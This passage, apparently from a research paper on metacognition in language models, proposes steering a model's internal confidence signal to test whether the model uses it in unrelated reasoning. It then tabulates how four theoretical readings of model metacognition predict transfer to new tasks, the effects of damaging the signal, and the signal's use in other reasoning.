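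Finally, they could test whether the model uses the signal when reasoning about something else. They might steer a model towards low confidence while it answers a question on medieval history, and later ask it how much time an editor should set aside to check its history chapter. The visible answer must contain no sign of doubt, or the model could base its estimate on the text instead of the signal.

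| Reading | Transfer to new tasks | Damage to the confidence signal | Use in unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order control | Only where the model can estimate how the new task's answers will turn out | Nothing represents confidence separately, so the damage changes the estimates behind the answers, and abstention and reports change with them | Conclusions about the subject matter, but none about the model's reliability |
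| Procedural metacognition | To tasks that produce the same processing cues, once the model has learned a new standard and threshold | Abstention gets worse, while reports can survive if they rest on other evidence | None, because the signal only guides the activity it comes from |
| Nonconceptual metarepresentation | To any task where the represented property, such as reliability, matters, including new forms of control | Every form of control that uses the signal gets worse together, and reports do so only if they draw on it | Limited: other processes can use the signal to weigh information, but it does not combine freely with beliefs |
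| Conceptual metarepresentation | To any task the model can understand, including a reversed betting rule after a single explanation | Abstention and reports get worse together, and damage to abstention alone counts against this reading of abstention | Wide: the model can work out what its uncertainty implies for other plans |
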